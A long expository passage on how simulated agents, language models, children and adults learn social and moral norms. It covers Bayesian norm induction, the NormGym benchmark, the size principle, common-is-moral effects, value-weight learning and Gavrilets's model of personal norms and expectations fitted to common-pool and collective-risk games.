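Tan and Ong told their participants which norm to consider. In real life, a newcomer must work out which of many possible rules people are following while going about her own affairs. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that do this.

Oldenburg and Tan call their framework a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act step by step in a shared environment, and each collects its own reward. Their agents gather apples, which grow back faster where there are more of them and more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. Each agent has a role and a patch of land. The possible norms include a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty.

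Formally, a norm is a function $\nu$ that equals 1 if an agent's history of situations and actions breaks the rule, and 0 if it does not. Agent $i$ starts with a prior probability for each norm,

$$P_i^0(\nu)=P_i\left(\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\nu(h_j^t)\bigr)\geq 1-\epsilon\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of agents, $H$ is the number of steps and $h_j^t$ is agent $j$'s history at step $t$. In words, this is $i$'s initial confidence that the agents will comply at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time, where $\epsilon$ allows for some violations.

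Oldenburg and Tan then change what each agent tries to maximise. They take its ordinary reward $R_i$ and subtract a cost $C_i(\nu)$ for every norm it breaks, multiplied by its current confidence that the norm exists. In slightly simplified notation,

$$R'_i=R_i-\sum_{\nu}P_i(\nu\mid h)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

In the experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a ban carries a penalty of 1. If we ignore the small penalty for moving, taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 0.95 to an agent that gives the ban a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 to an agent that gives it a probability of 0.95. Both agents like apples equally, just as the mother who stopped smacking had the same preferences before and after. In practice, the agents used shortcuts. In some experiments they obeyed a norm once their confidence in it reached 0.95. In others they drew norms at random, according to their confidence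 in each, and obeyed those for a few steps before drawing again.

After watching the other agents take actions $a_{-i}$ in situation $s$, the agent updates its confidence in each norm:

$$P_i^{t+1}(\nu)\propto \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h,s,\nu)\,P_i^{t}(\nu)$$

The factor $\pi_{-i}$ is the probability that the others would act as they did if they were pursuing their own rewards while obeying $\nu$. The agent calculates it by working out how good each action would be for someone in the others' position who obeyed the norm, and assuming that better actions are more likely to be chosen. An agent that walks around an apple on someone else's land gives up a reward, which it has little reason to do unless a rule forbids taking the apple. If such a detour is three times as likely with the ban as without it, six detours are enough to raise an observer's confidence in the ban from 0.05 to above 0.95.

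Oldenburg and Tan have each agent assume that all the others already know the norms for certain and plan by them. This assumption of shared norms lets the agent infer the norms directly, without the much harder calculation of first inferring what everyone else believes about them.

### Too many rules

In the main learning experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It considered 68 possible norms and gave each a prior probability of 0.05. It did most of its learning within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By step 300 its average recall was 0.83, so it had accepted most of the norms the others followed. Its average precision was only 0.32, so the others did not follow about two thirds of the norms it had accepted. These averages imply that it had accepted about 13 norms, of which about four were real.

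Some of the false norms came from situations that never arose. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Other false norms overlapped. A ban that applies above 30% dirt also covers everything above 40%, but the newcomer updated its confidence in each norm separately, so accepting one did not lead it to discard the other as redundant. The newcomer also missed a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4, because it often took failure to comply as a sign that the duty did not exist.

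Oldenburg and Tan also gave agents limited lifespans and replaced those that died with newcomers that knew none of the norms. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the group eventually forgot all of them. Newcomers could see everyone obeying a ban, but each duty applied to a single role, and a newcomer usually had only one older agent in that role to learn from. Agents also resampled the norms they obeyed every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left the next generation even less to observe.

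In a final experiment, three agents started with no established norms and no punishment. They still came to agree on some norms, many of which were useless. One of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan think the likely cause is the agents' built-in aversion to breaking norms, which can stabilise a rule whether or not it is useful. The agents' assumption that they all share the same norms probably contributes too. When one agent is only trying out a rule, the others think it knows the rule, so they become more confident in the rule and start to follow it themselves.

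This shows that a group can come to believe in a norm that none of its members held at the start and that benefits nobody, but not how often this happens among people, who can ask each other what a rule is for.

### People and language models as newcomers

The 2024 learner chose from a list that contained the right answers, but people and language models have to think of the possible rules themselves. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this.

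In NormGym, a newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or other public place with 5 to 9 other agents, and has errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Everyone there is subject to one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag, or sitting in the area reserved for their shirt colour. Agents can break the norm, but a red X visible to all then appears on them. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and updates a written statement of its current guess along the way. Li and colleagues then place it in new episodes and count a success only if it completes its errands without breaking the norm.

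Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes in the familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm rather than following it. They also recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a set of 25. The human score of 88.0% uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but is weak evidence of how well a typical person would do.

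The models also made poor use of what other agents did. Their beliefs became more accurate mainly after they broke the norm themselves, less so after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. For 56 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. During those steps, other agents made 173 moves that should have received a red X if the belief were true, and none did. Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate and public X, so a Bayesian would have dropped the belief after the first such move, but GPT-5.6 Sol dropped it only after receiving an X itself.

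Most of the human participants said they had relied either on watching others or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. That fits the Bayesian account, although people's reports of what influenced them are not very reliable, as Latané and Darley's bystander experiments showed.

Like Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, the language models accepted too many rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose only from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

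Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a similar problem in written debates. Their newcomer was a small language model that could see the other participants' reasoning only if its own messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol. Otherwise, the others gave no useful reply. When individual participants also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those along with the norm. It did so even under a 200-word limit, when copying one habit, beginning with a sonnet, left fewer words for its argument. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

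GPT-5.6 Sol did better on this point in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit as well. It still followed six of the eight perfectly. It may have done better because a red X shows exactly which move broke the norm, whereas silence in a debate could be a response to anything in the message. When neighbours disapprove, it is usually similarly unclear what they are reacting to.

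These norms are arbitrary by design, so that a model cannot succeed by reproducing a rule from its training data. This also removes clues that people have in moral cases. For example, a mother trying to work out whether her new neighbours object to smacking can consider that it hurts the child. How people learn general moral rules from a few examples is a further question.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

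Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and Oldenburg and Tan's agents have none. Their prior is about how often others will comply, so it is an empirical expectation. Because the agents assume that norms are shared, they infer the norms directly from what others do. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this assumption may be false, since the other agents may be uncertain too.

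The assumption that everyone else knows the norms fails under pluralistic ignorance, as on the street where every parent smacks only because she believes the others approve. A newcomer who makes this assumption will treat each parent she sees smacking as independent evidence of a norm in favour of it. If twenty parents are all guessing, she will be as confident as if they all knew. She would reach the same conclusion on a street where the parents do approve, so watching them cannot tell her which street she lives on. The agents in the 2024 model could not be in pluralistic ignorance themselves, because they have no personal norms that could differ from what they think the group's norms are.

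A parent might learn from an anonymous survey that most of her neighbours dislike smacking. Her normative expectation should change, even though she hasn't seen anyone act differently. The 2024 model cannot use this information, because an agent's only evidence is what others do.

A better model would keep a separate estimate of what each person believes. One method that Wynn and colleagues tried does something like this by recording what the newcomer thinks each other participant believes the norm to be, and revising these estimates after every debate. Newcomers that used it still copied irrelevant habits, though somewhat less than those using a simpler method of stating the rule. Even this method only estimates which rule the others believe to be in force. It does not estimate whether they think the rule is right, which is what the mother on the street of reluctant parents most needs to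 know.

### A motive fixed in advance

Oldenburg and Tan's agents care about norms because of the cost $C_i$. NormGym uses rewards to make its agents care. Each completed errand earns 10 and a violation subtracts 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both errands. These studies can explain how a newcomer learns what a group expects, but not why she cares about meeting those expectations. An agent with $C_i=0$ could learn the same norms from the same observations and then break all of them.

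Oldenburg and Tan explicitly set aside the question of motivation, partly because designers can often build the motivation to comply into a machine. They suggest that their framework could help separate two effects of punishment, which gives people both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it. When the bystander in the cafeteria objects, the visitor learns both that people there return their trays and that someone may embarrass her if she does not.

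These agents fit the motive-plus-belief claim about moral change. They have a stable motive to comply with norms and changing beliefs about what the norms are, and nothing else in them resembles a moral value. Oldenburg and Tan built them that way, so their success is not evidence that people are like this. It does show that such agents could learn most of a group's rules, pass some of them on and keep to them without supervision. Seeing people do the same is therefore not enough to conclude that they value the rules for their own sake.

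Unlike people, the agents receive the same penalty of 1 for breaking any prohibition, so moving while facing east is as bad for them as stealing apples. Most people would feel much worse about hurting a child than about leaving a tray on a table, even if they were equally sure that others disapproved of both. The framework can represent this difference because the penalty $C_i(\nu)$ may vary between norms. But setting a higher penalty for hurting a child, without deriving it from what others expect, adds something very like a moral value to the model by hand.

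## How people learn moral rules and whose interests count

A newcomer who has worked out that her neighbours disapprove of hitting children still has much to learn about the rule. It may forbid only hitting a child, or also standing by while another parent does. It may apply only to people on her street, or to everyone. She also has to learn how much a child's pain matters compared with a parent's wish for quiet. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents did not have to learn this, because their designers set the penalties in advance.

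### How far a rule extends

Children seldom hear everything a rule covers, and most of their moral instruction is "no" or "don't". In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that children can infer the rest using the size principle, which also helps explain how they learn words. Under this principle, if two hypotheses fit the evidence and one covers only part of what the other covers, the narrower one gains more support, and its advantage grows with each further example.

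In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

Now suppose a child hears adults condemn four events, in each of which somebody hurt a child. A narrow rule would forbid hurting children. A broad rule would also forbid letting them get hurt. Say there are 40 kinds of event in which someone hurts a child and 60 in which someone lets it happen. If each example is a random draw from everything the rule forbids, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

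$$\frac{(1/40)^4}{(1/100)^4}=2.5^4\approx 39$$

A child who first thought the two rules equally likely should now be about 97.5% sure of the narrow one. If she then hears someone blamed for letting a child get hurt, she has to reject the narrow rule.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the examples are drawn at random. Adults may correct children mainly for what they do, because that is what adults notice. In that case, four scoldings for hitting are equally likely under both rules, so they give the child no evidence about whether standing by is also wrong. Nichols's claim that the narrow reading is rational therefore needs an assumption about how adults choose their examples, and a small child can hardly check that assumption.

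People do read rules this way. A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes experiments by Nichols and his co-authors in which participants saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. When every example showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other cases of causing an outcome but not to cases of failing to prevent one. To teach them that the rule also covered failures to prevent, the experimenters had to include such failures among the examples.

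In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough. With the numbers above, one example would raise the child's confidence only to 0.71, so participants probably already had some expectation about the rule. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to forbid an act because most of the rules they have learned do. In their experiments, participants who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule that way too, so the expectation can change with evidence.

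Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, asked instead whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided in all but one version into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. Participants watched four inhabitants, all from the same group, break an unknown rule by wearing, for example, a ribbon. If the rule applied to everyone, four offenders in a row from one group would be a strange coincidence if that group made up a fifth of the population, but unremarkable if it made up four fifths.

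| Share of the population in the offenders' group | Participants who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction for an unbiased Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

Participants moved in the predicted direction, but they extended the rule to the other group far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior bias towards rules that apply to everyone. A fixed prior cannot be the whole explanation, because different rows require very different priors. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, matching the first row requires a prior that makes an inclusive rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one, but matching the last requires one that makes it only a little over twice as likely. People seem to have given the group sizes less weight than the size principle does.

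The same researchers tested 120 children. Five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody in about 60% of scorable trials, whether the offenders' group was small or large. Seven- and eight-year-olds did so in 24% of trials when that group was small and 55% when it was large. This is evidence against the view that children automatically assume a rule applies only within a group.

In all these experiments, participants change their beliefs about a rule. A participant can conclude that Glerks must not wear ribbons without having any objection to ribbons. *Learning social rules* objects that moral rules should not be arbitrary in this way, because people can ask what a rule is for and revise it to serve that purpose better. For example, it is hard to think of a purpose for the right to vote that applies only to men. A mother who decides that the rule against smacking exists to spare children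 pain might also conclude that she should not stand by while her neighbour smacks a child, even if she has never heard anyone blamed for standing by. But she has to think that sparing children pain is worth doing, and she cannot get that judgement from the size principle.

### Agreement as evidence of what is right

A learner also has to decide whether a moral claim holds for everyone or only by some local standard. May explains Nichols's account of this with an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can conclude that both claims are right, each for its own hemisphere. Nichols thinks people treat moral disagreement in much the same way, which is why they tend to regard "Stealing is wrong" as universal and "Don't marry your cousin" as relative.

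Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report several experiments in which people used consensus to infer whether a claim is universally true. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, summarise the finding that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when they hear that the vast majority agree on it than when they hear that a bare majority do.

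This is how the mother can get from a belief about her neighbours to the belief that smacking is wrong. If she thinks there is a fact about whether smacking is wrong, and that other parents are decent judges of it, their agreement is evidence, and she can change her mind without wanting to please them. Under the motive-plus-belief claim, she must want to please them. The two explanations would make different predictions if she learned that all her neighbours had taken their opinion from one television programme, because she would value their approval as much as before but their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

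Nichols also uses these findings to argue that ordinary beliefs about universal moral truth are rational. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) reply in *Simulating Metaethics* that this argument rests on substantive assumptions, and their challenge centres on the independence of people's moral beliefs.

Simulations by Sytsma and colleagues show how quickly opinions can stop being independent. Each of 1,000 simulated people held one of two views and sampled the views of others. Universalists, who believed in a universal truth, switched sides once they estimated that at least 70% of people disagreed with them. Relativists kept their view, although near-unanimity could turn them into universalists. When everyone started as a universalist, the population soon agreed completely unless the initial split was almost exactly even. When everyone started as a relativist, the population agreed only if roughly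 two thirds initially held the same view. The simulated people had no evidence except one another's opinions, so their final agreement is no better a guide to the truth than the initial majority was.

People's statements about universal truth may also partly reflect politeness. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants gave different answers when asked to give those they thought would please someone who agreed or disagreed with them. However, only telling them that such a person would evaluate them made no difference.

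### Judging common behaviour more moral

People's moral judgements also respond to how common a behaviour is, even when nobody tells them what others think of it. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) tested this in nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish behaviour was. Participants judged altruistic behaviour and, more surprisingly, selfish behaviour to be more moral when it was common than when it was rare.

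In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked 2,671 participants across six studies for their views of a behaviour, told them that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and asked again. The 80% figure made participants rate the behaviour as more moral and more widely approved of, and made them more willing to do it themselves. The 20% figure had a smaller, opposite effect.

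Information about conduct changed both participants' personal norms (their own moral judgements) and their normative expectations (their beliefs about what other people consider moral), but it changed the expectations more. Deutchman and colleagues relied on what participants said they would do, so the studies do not show whether anyone's conduct changed.

They also compared kinds of behaviour, because Bicchieri's theory implies that people should be less sensitive to others when a rule concerns harm. Participants did revise their views less about harm than about fairness or convention, which fits her distinction between moral rules and social norms. It also fits Baumard's point about saving water in Bogotá, that what is fair can depend on what others are doing. Someone with a constant standard of fairness might reasonably change her verdict on keeping more than an equal share after learning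 that 80% of people do it, whereas the number of parents who smack their children doesn't change how much a smack hurts.

Surveys find the same association outside the laboratory. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people think a behaviour is, across 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. Much of this correlation must arise because people avoid behaviour they think is inappropriate. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to think it more justified. But people who cheat on their taxes have a motive to believe both that cheating is common and that it is justified,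 so their own conduct could explain both answers.

People also tend to confuse what is common with what is moral. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that participants associated "common" with "moral", inferred each from the other, and mixed them up when recalling what they had read. A parent who says that smacking is right may be relying partly on a memory that it is common.

A tendency to approve of whatever is common would have favoured smacking in New Zealand in 1985, when most parents accepted it. Such a tendency can speed up a change already under way, but something else has to start the change and give it a direction. One candidate is moral argument theory, which holds that norms move towards the side with the better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) set out to test this theory in *Global directions of change in moral norms*,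 using 33 moral issues and surveys from 94 societies.

### Inferring how much others care about whom

Arguments about harm move only people to whom the victim matters. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people learn to weigh one person's welfare against another's. A slightly condensed version of person $i$'s utility is

$$U_i=(1-\gamma_i)R_i+\gamma_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}R_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\phi_{ij}+\sum_{p}w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

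where $R_j$ is the welfare of person $j$, $\gamma_i$ is how much $i$ cares about others as opposed to herself, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight she gives to $j$ in particular. That weight has two sources. One is $\phi_{ij}$, her personal attachment to $j$. The other is a set of principles, each with a weight $w_i^p$, that count when a certain relationship holds between them ($f^p=1$). The relationships are being kin, belonging to the same group, having a history of mutual help, belonging to the same wider cooperative community, and simply being people. A sixth principle, concern for oneself, fixes $\gamma_i$ at one minus its weight.

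Suppose a mother gives weights of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to all people, and ignore personal attachments. Her own child falls under the last three principles and gets $\alpha=0.6$, a neighbour's child gets 0.3, and a child abroad gets 0.1. With $\gamma=0.6$, she will give up one unit of her own welfare if her child gains more than about 1.1 units. The neighbour's child would have to gain more than about 2.2 units, and the child abroad more than about 6.7.

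A learner who watches such choices can infer the weights behind them with Bayes' rule, assuming that people usually choose what they value more. She also assumes that the weights of people in a group cluster around an average, so she can learn something about the whole group from a few members' choices. In simulations, learners saw 500 to 2,000 decisions, mostly by their kin and their own group. They soon had good estimates for these people but remained unsure about the other group.

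At this stage the learner has changed only her beliefs about what others value, not her own values.

### Changing one's own weights

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two further motives, which they call meta-values because they are preferences about which values to hold. They summarise the motive for external alignment as "We value the values of those we value". The learner $L$ chooses her own weights to maximise

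$$U_{\text{external}}=-\sum_i\alpha_{Li}\sum_p\bigl(w_L^p-w_i^p\bigr)^2$$

For a learner with given attachments, the best choice of weights is an average of other people's weights in which the people she values most count most. If a girl values her mother three times as much as her teacher, and her mother gives their own group a weight of 0.4 while her teacher gives it 0, the girl will settle on 0.3. Her new weights may then lead her to value more people, whose weights also enter the average. Simulated learners who were strongly attached to a caregiver ended up with nearly the same values as the caregiver, while those who were weakly attached drifted towards their group's average.

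External alignment averages existing values, so it cannot produce values outside their range. In a society where nobody cares about strangers, it cannot produce someone who does, but it can spread the values of an unusual person who is already there. When an impartial exemplar influenced 25% or 75% of a parochial population, the population's values shifted within a generation, and the shift was larger at 75%. The shift lasted for some time but did not grow unless the exemplar kept influencing later generations, as a saint might through stories.

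Internal alignment can produce values that nobody held before. The learner tries to make her principles agree with how she feels about particular people, by maximising

$$U_{\text{internal}}=-\sum_i\Bigl[\alpha_{Li}-\sum_p w_L^p f^p(L,i)\Bigr]^2$$

where $\alpha_{Li}$ includes her attachments and uses her old weights. Imagine ten outsiders whom she values at 0.1 each, purely because they are people. She becomes attached to one of them with $\phi=1$, so that she now values him at 1.1. If we consider only these ten, the single weight that fits her feelings best is their average, 0.2. Her affection for one outsider has doubled the weight she gives to the other nine.

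Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a father with homophobic views who discovers that his own child is gay. He loves the child more than his principles allow, and he can remove the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. He could also love his child less, make an exception for the child, or live with the inconsistency. The model includes only the first solution.

The simulations of change over generations began with 20 parochial agents in two groups. In each generation, some agents formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen agent. When 5% did so, values hardly changed. At 15%, the population became impartial after many generations, and at 25%, impartial principles predominated after three. If agents instead became attached to those they met most often, who were usually from their own group, this shift took about ten generations even at 25%. Without internal alignment,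 values changed little or not at all, whatever the percentage.

A population that started impartial stayed impartial even when most new attachments were within groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect". But all the attachments in these generational simulations were positive. In a separate simulation of single learners, hating one individual made an impartial learner more parochial. The apparent tendency towards progress therefore depends on assuming that people come to love outsiders and not to hate them.

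The simulations show that this mechanism could produce rapid change, but they don't show that it has. May offers some evidence from the United States, where polls found that attitudes towards gay people improved across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. Younger people replacing older ones can explain only a small part of that improvement. May thinks a larger cause was people learning that relatives, friends and colleagues they already loved were gay. But people also saw others' attitudes towards gay people change during those years, so the polls would also fit the explanation that people updated their beliefs about social expectations.

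A learner who changes her weights does more than update a belief. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that her mother cares about strangers, but not to decide whether to care about them herself. Once she adopts a weight for strangers, their welfare enters her utility directly, and she will help one even when she loses something by it and doesn't expect it to bring her closer to her mother. The model leaves out any concern for reputation, so she would do this even if nobody could find out. This counts against treating the two meta-values as her only terminal values, which would be one way to maintain that her ends are fixed.

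Her new values may still depend on her beliefs about other people. If she discovered that her mother had never cared about strangers, external alignment would bring the weight she gives them back down. A weight she had acquired by loving an outsider would not depend on her mother's values in the same way, although external alignment would still move it towards the values of the people around her.

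## Personal norms and expectations measured side by side

A mother's view of smacking may depend partly on what her neighbours do, and her own behaviour may depend partly on her view. To separate these influences, a researcher has to measure her behaviour, her view and her expectations repeatedly. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) models all three as separate quantities that change together. Gavrilets and his colleagues later fitted the model to the choices of about a thousand people in Spain and China.

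### One equation for action and three for beliefs

The model describes people who repeatedly choose how much of something to do, such as how many fish to take from a shared pond. A person's action is $x$, her personal norm is $y$, her normative expectation is $\tilde y$ (what she believes her peers think right, on average) and her empirical expectation is $\tilde x$ (what she believes they will do, on average). An authority may also promote some amount $G$. She chooses $x$ to maximise

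$$u=\pi(x,\tilde x)-\tfrac12A_1(x-y)^2-\tfrac12A_2(x-\tilde y)^2-\tfrac12A_3(x-\tilde x)^2-\tfrac12A_4(x-G)^2$$

where $\pi$ is her material payoff. The other terms are the costs of acting against her own view, of her peers' disapproval, of being out of step with what they do, and of defying the authority. The costs are squared, so large departures hurt much more than small ones, and her best choice is a compromise:

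$$x=B_0\theta+B_1y+B_2\tilde y+B_3\tilde x+B_4G$$

Here $\theta$ is the action that maximizes her payoff. If her payoff falls quadratically, with steepness $D$, as her action moves away from $\theta$, then $B_1=A_1/(D+A_1+A_2+A_3+A_4)$. The other weights have the same form, and all the weights add up to 1.

After acting, she sees that her peers' average action was $X$, and revises her norm and her expectations:

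$$y'=y+\alpha_1(x-y)+\beta_1(X-y)+\gamma_1(G-y)$$
$$\tilde y'=\tilde y+\alpha_2(y-\tilde y)+\beta_2(X-\tilde y)+\gamma_2(G-\tilde y)$$
$$\tilde x'=\tilde x+\alpha_3(\tilde y-\tilde x)+\beta_3(X-\tilde x)+\gamma_3(G-\tilde x)$$

The $\alpha$ terms make her attitudes more consistent with each other and with what she does. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own view, moves her personal norm towards what she has just done. Social projection leads her to suppose that others think as she does. She also expects people to do what they think right, which Gavrilets calls a logic constraint. The $\beta$ terms move all three quantities towards what her peers did, through conformity for her personal norm and through learning about others for the two expectations. The $\gamma$ terms move all three towards the authority's message.

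Here is one round with invented numbers, in smacks per month. A mother thinks she should never smack ($y=0$), but believes that other parents think 4 is right ($\tilde y=4$) and actually smack 6 times ($\tilde x=6$). Five would bring her the most peace at home ($\theta=5$), and a government campaign asks for none ($G=0$). If $B_0$ to $B_4$ are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, then

$$x=0.1(5)+0.4(0)+0.1(4)+0.3(6)+0.1(0)=2.7$$

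She then learns that the other parents averaged only 3. With every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 0.2 and every $\gamma$ set to 0.1, her attitudes change as follows.

| | Before | Consistency ($\alpha$) | Others' conduct ($\beta$) | Campaign ($\gamma$) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal norm | 0 | +0.54 | +0.60 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Normative expectation | 4 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 2.60 |
| Empirical expectation | 6 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 4.40 |

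The parent has learned that other parents smack their children half as often as she believed, yet she now thinks it right to smack about once a month. Almost half of that shift comes from adjusting her view to match her own behaviour. Next month she will smack slightly less often, about 2.5 times, and feel less discomfort about it.

### What stays fixed in the model

Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, treat the $A$ weights as constant for each person, while her personal norm and expectations change with new information. Their example is someone who sees no reason to wash her hands until she learns about the social benefits. She may always have wanted to protect other people, so this looks like a change in her beliefs but not her goals. But in the smacking example, the dissonance term changed the mother's moral view even though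 her own smacking gave her no evidence about whether it is right.

The mother closes a fixed fraction of each gap, however confident she was beforehand, so her updates aren't Bayesian either. Under Bayes' rule, she would move less if she was already confident.

The weights describe a single decision, and can be a poor guide to where a group ends up. Suppose that everybody is alike, no authority intervenes, and all the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $B$ coefficients are positive. Once nothing changes any more, everyone's norm and expectations must equal what everyone does. Putting $x$ in place of $y$, $\tilde y$ and $\tilde x$ in the action equation gives

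$$x=B_0\theta+(1-B_0)x,\quad\text{so}\quad x=\theta$$

Even a very small weight on material payoff eventually brings the whole group to the self-interested outcome, and everyone comes to believe that outcome is right. People who never revise their personal norm would prevent this.

### Games that lasted for weeks

*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) analysed two kinds of game. In both, participants made one decision a day and the researchers shuffled them into new anonymous groups of six each time.

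The common-pool game ran for 35 days, once in Spain and once in China. Each day participants received 30 points and decided how many to put into a common account, which represented extracting from a shared resource. The account paid less per point the more the group put in. Under the payoffs in the instructions, each player would get about 128 points if all six group members put in 14, the best amount for the group, and about 79 if all six put in 24, the Nash equilibrium. Someone who put in all 30 while the others put in 14 would get about 201. In each country, half of the participants saw a daily message that 14 each would maximise the group's profit.

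Before deciding, participants stated how many points a member of their group should put in. They then guessed how many the other five would put in, and how many those five thought a member should put in. The researchers paid them for accurate guesses, checking the second guess against the others' answers to the first question. After each round, participants saw what the others had put in, but not what they had said a member should put in.

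In the supplement to the paper, Gavrilets and colleagues estimate the values towards which the averages were heading.

| Common-pool game | Participants | Points put in | Personal norm | Normative expectation | Empirical expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, no message | 141 | 21.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Spain, message | 142 | 21.7 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| China, no message | 123 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
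| China, message | 103 | 22.8 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.5 |

In every condition, people ended up extracting 3.5 to 6.5 points more than they thought right. They predicted each other's conduct well but opinions less well. The average normative expectation would have matched the average personal norm if their guesses about opinions had been accurate, but in the Chinese group that saw the message it was 4.4 points higher. The message had lowered these participants' own idea of what was right, and they knew everyone had received it, but they thought it had changed other people's views much less. This is a mild form of pluralistic ignorance, and *Modeling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez) lists pluralistic ignorance among the ways harmful norms can persist. The gap is also further evidence against the identity claim, which rules out such differences.

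The game's wording may have confused some participants. The instructions described the selfish act as putting points into a "Common Account", and the daily message described it as contributing, so a large extraction could sound generous.

### Which attitudes weighed most

Gavrilets and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each participant, using that person's daily answers and choices. They fitted many versions of each equation, each with different terms left out, and averaged the results, giving more influence to versions that explained the data well without needless terms. They then averaged the estimates across participants and calculated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data. They could not estimate $B_4$, the direct weight of the message on action, because the message always recommended the same amount.

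In the common-pool games, personal norms and empirical expectations had the largest average weights in both countries. Normative expectations and material payoff had the smallest, although all four weights differed significantly from zero. The weak effect of normative expectations fits what Bicchieri and Xiao found when their two kinds of message conflicted. The large weight on personal norms is harder to reconcile with the many studies Bicchieri mentions in which personal norms did not predict behaviour.

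The setting may explain much of this. The players were strangers who could not identify one another, met in new groups every day and had no way to punish anyone during the game. Nobody could single them out for disapproval, so it makes sense that they gave it little weight. A mother who smacks her child outside a shop has more reason to worry about what other people think.

In the second kind of game, people had a clearer idea of what they owed each other. Gavrilets and colleagues reanalysed two collective-risk experiments, run in Spain in 2018 and 2020 with a total of 541 participants. Each day for 28 days, participants received 100 points and chose how many to contribute towards averting a disaster. If the six members of a group contributed at least 300 points in total, they kept their remaining points. Otherwise they lost everything with a probability of 0.9 in one half of the experiment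 and 0.6 in the other. A fair share was 50 points. If everyone gave that, each was certain to keep 50. If nobody gave anything, each would keep an average of 10 points at the higher risk and 40 at the lower.

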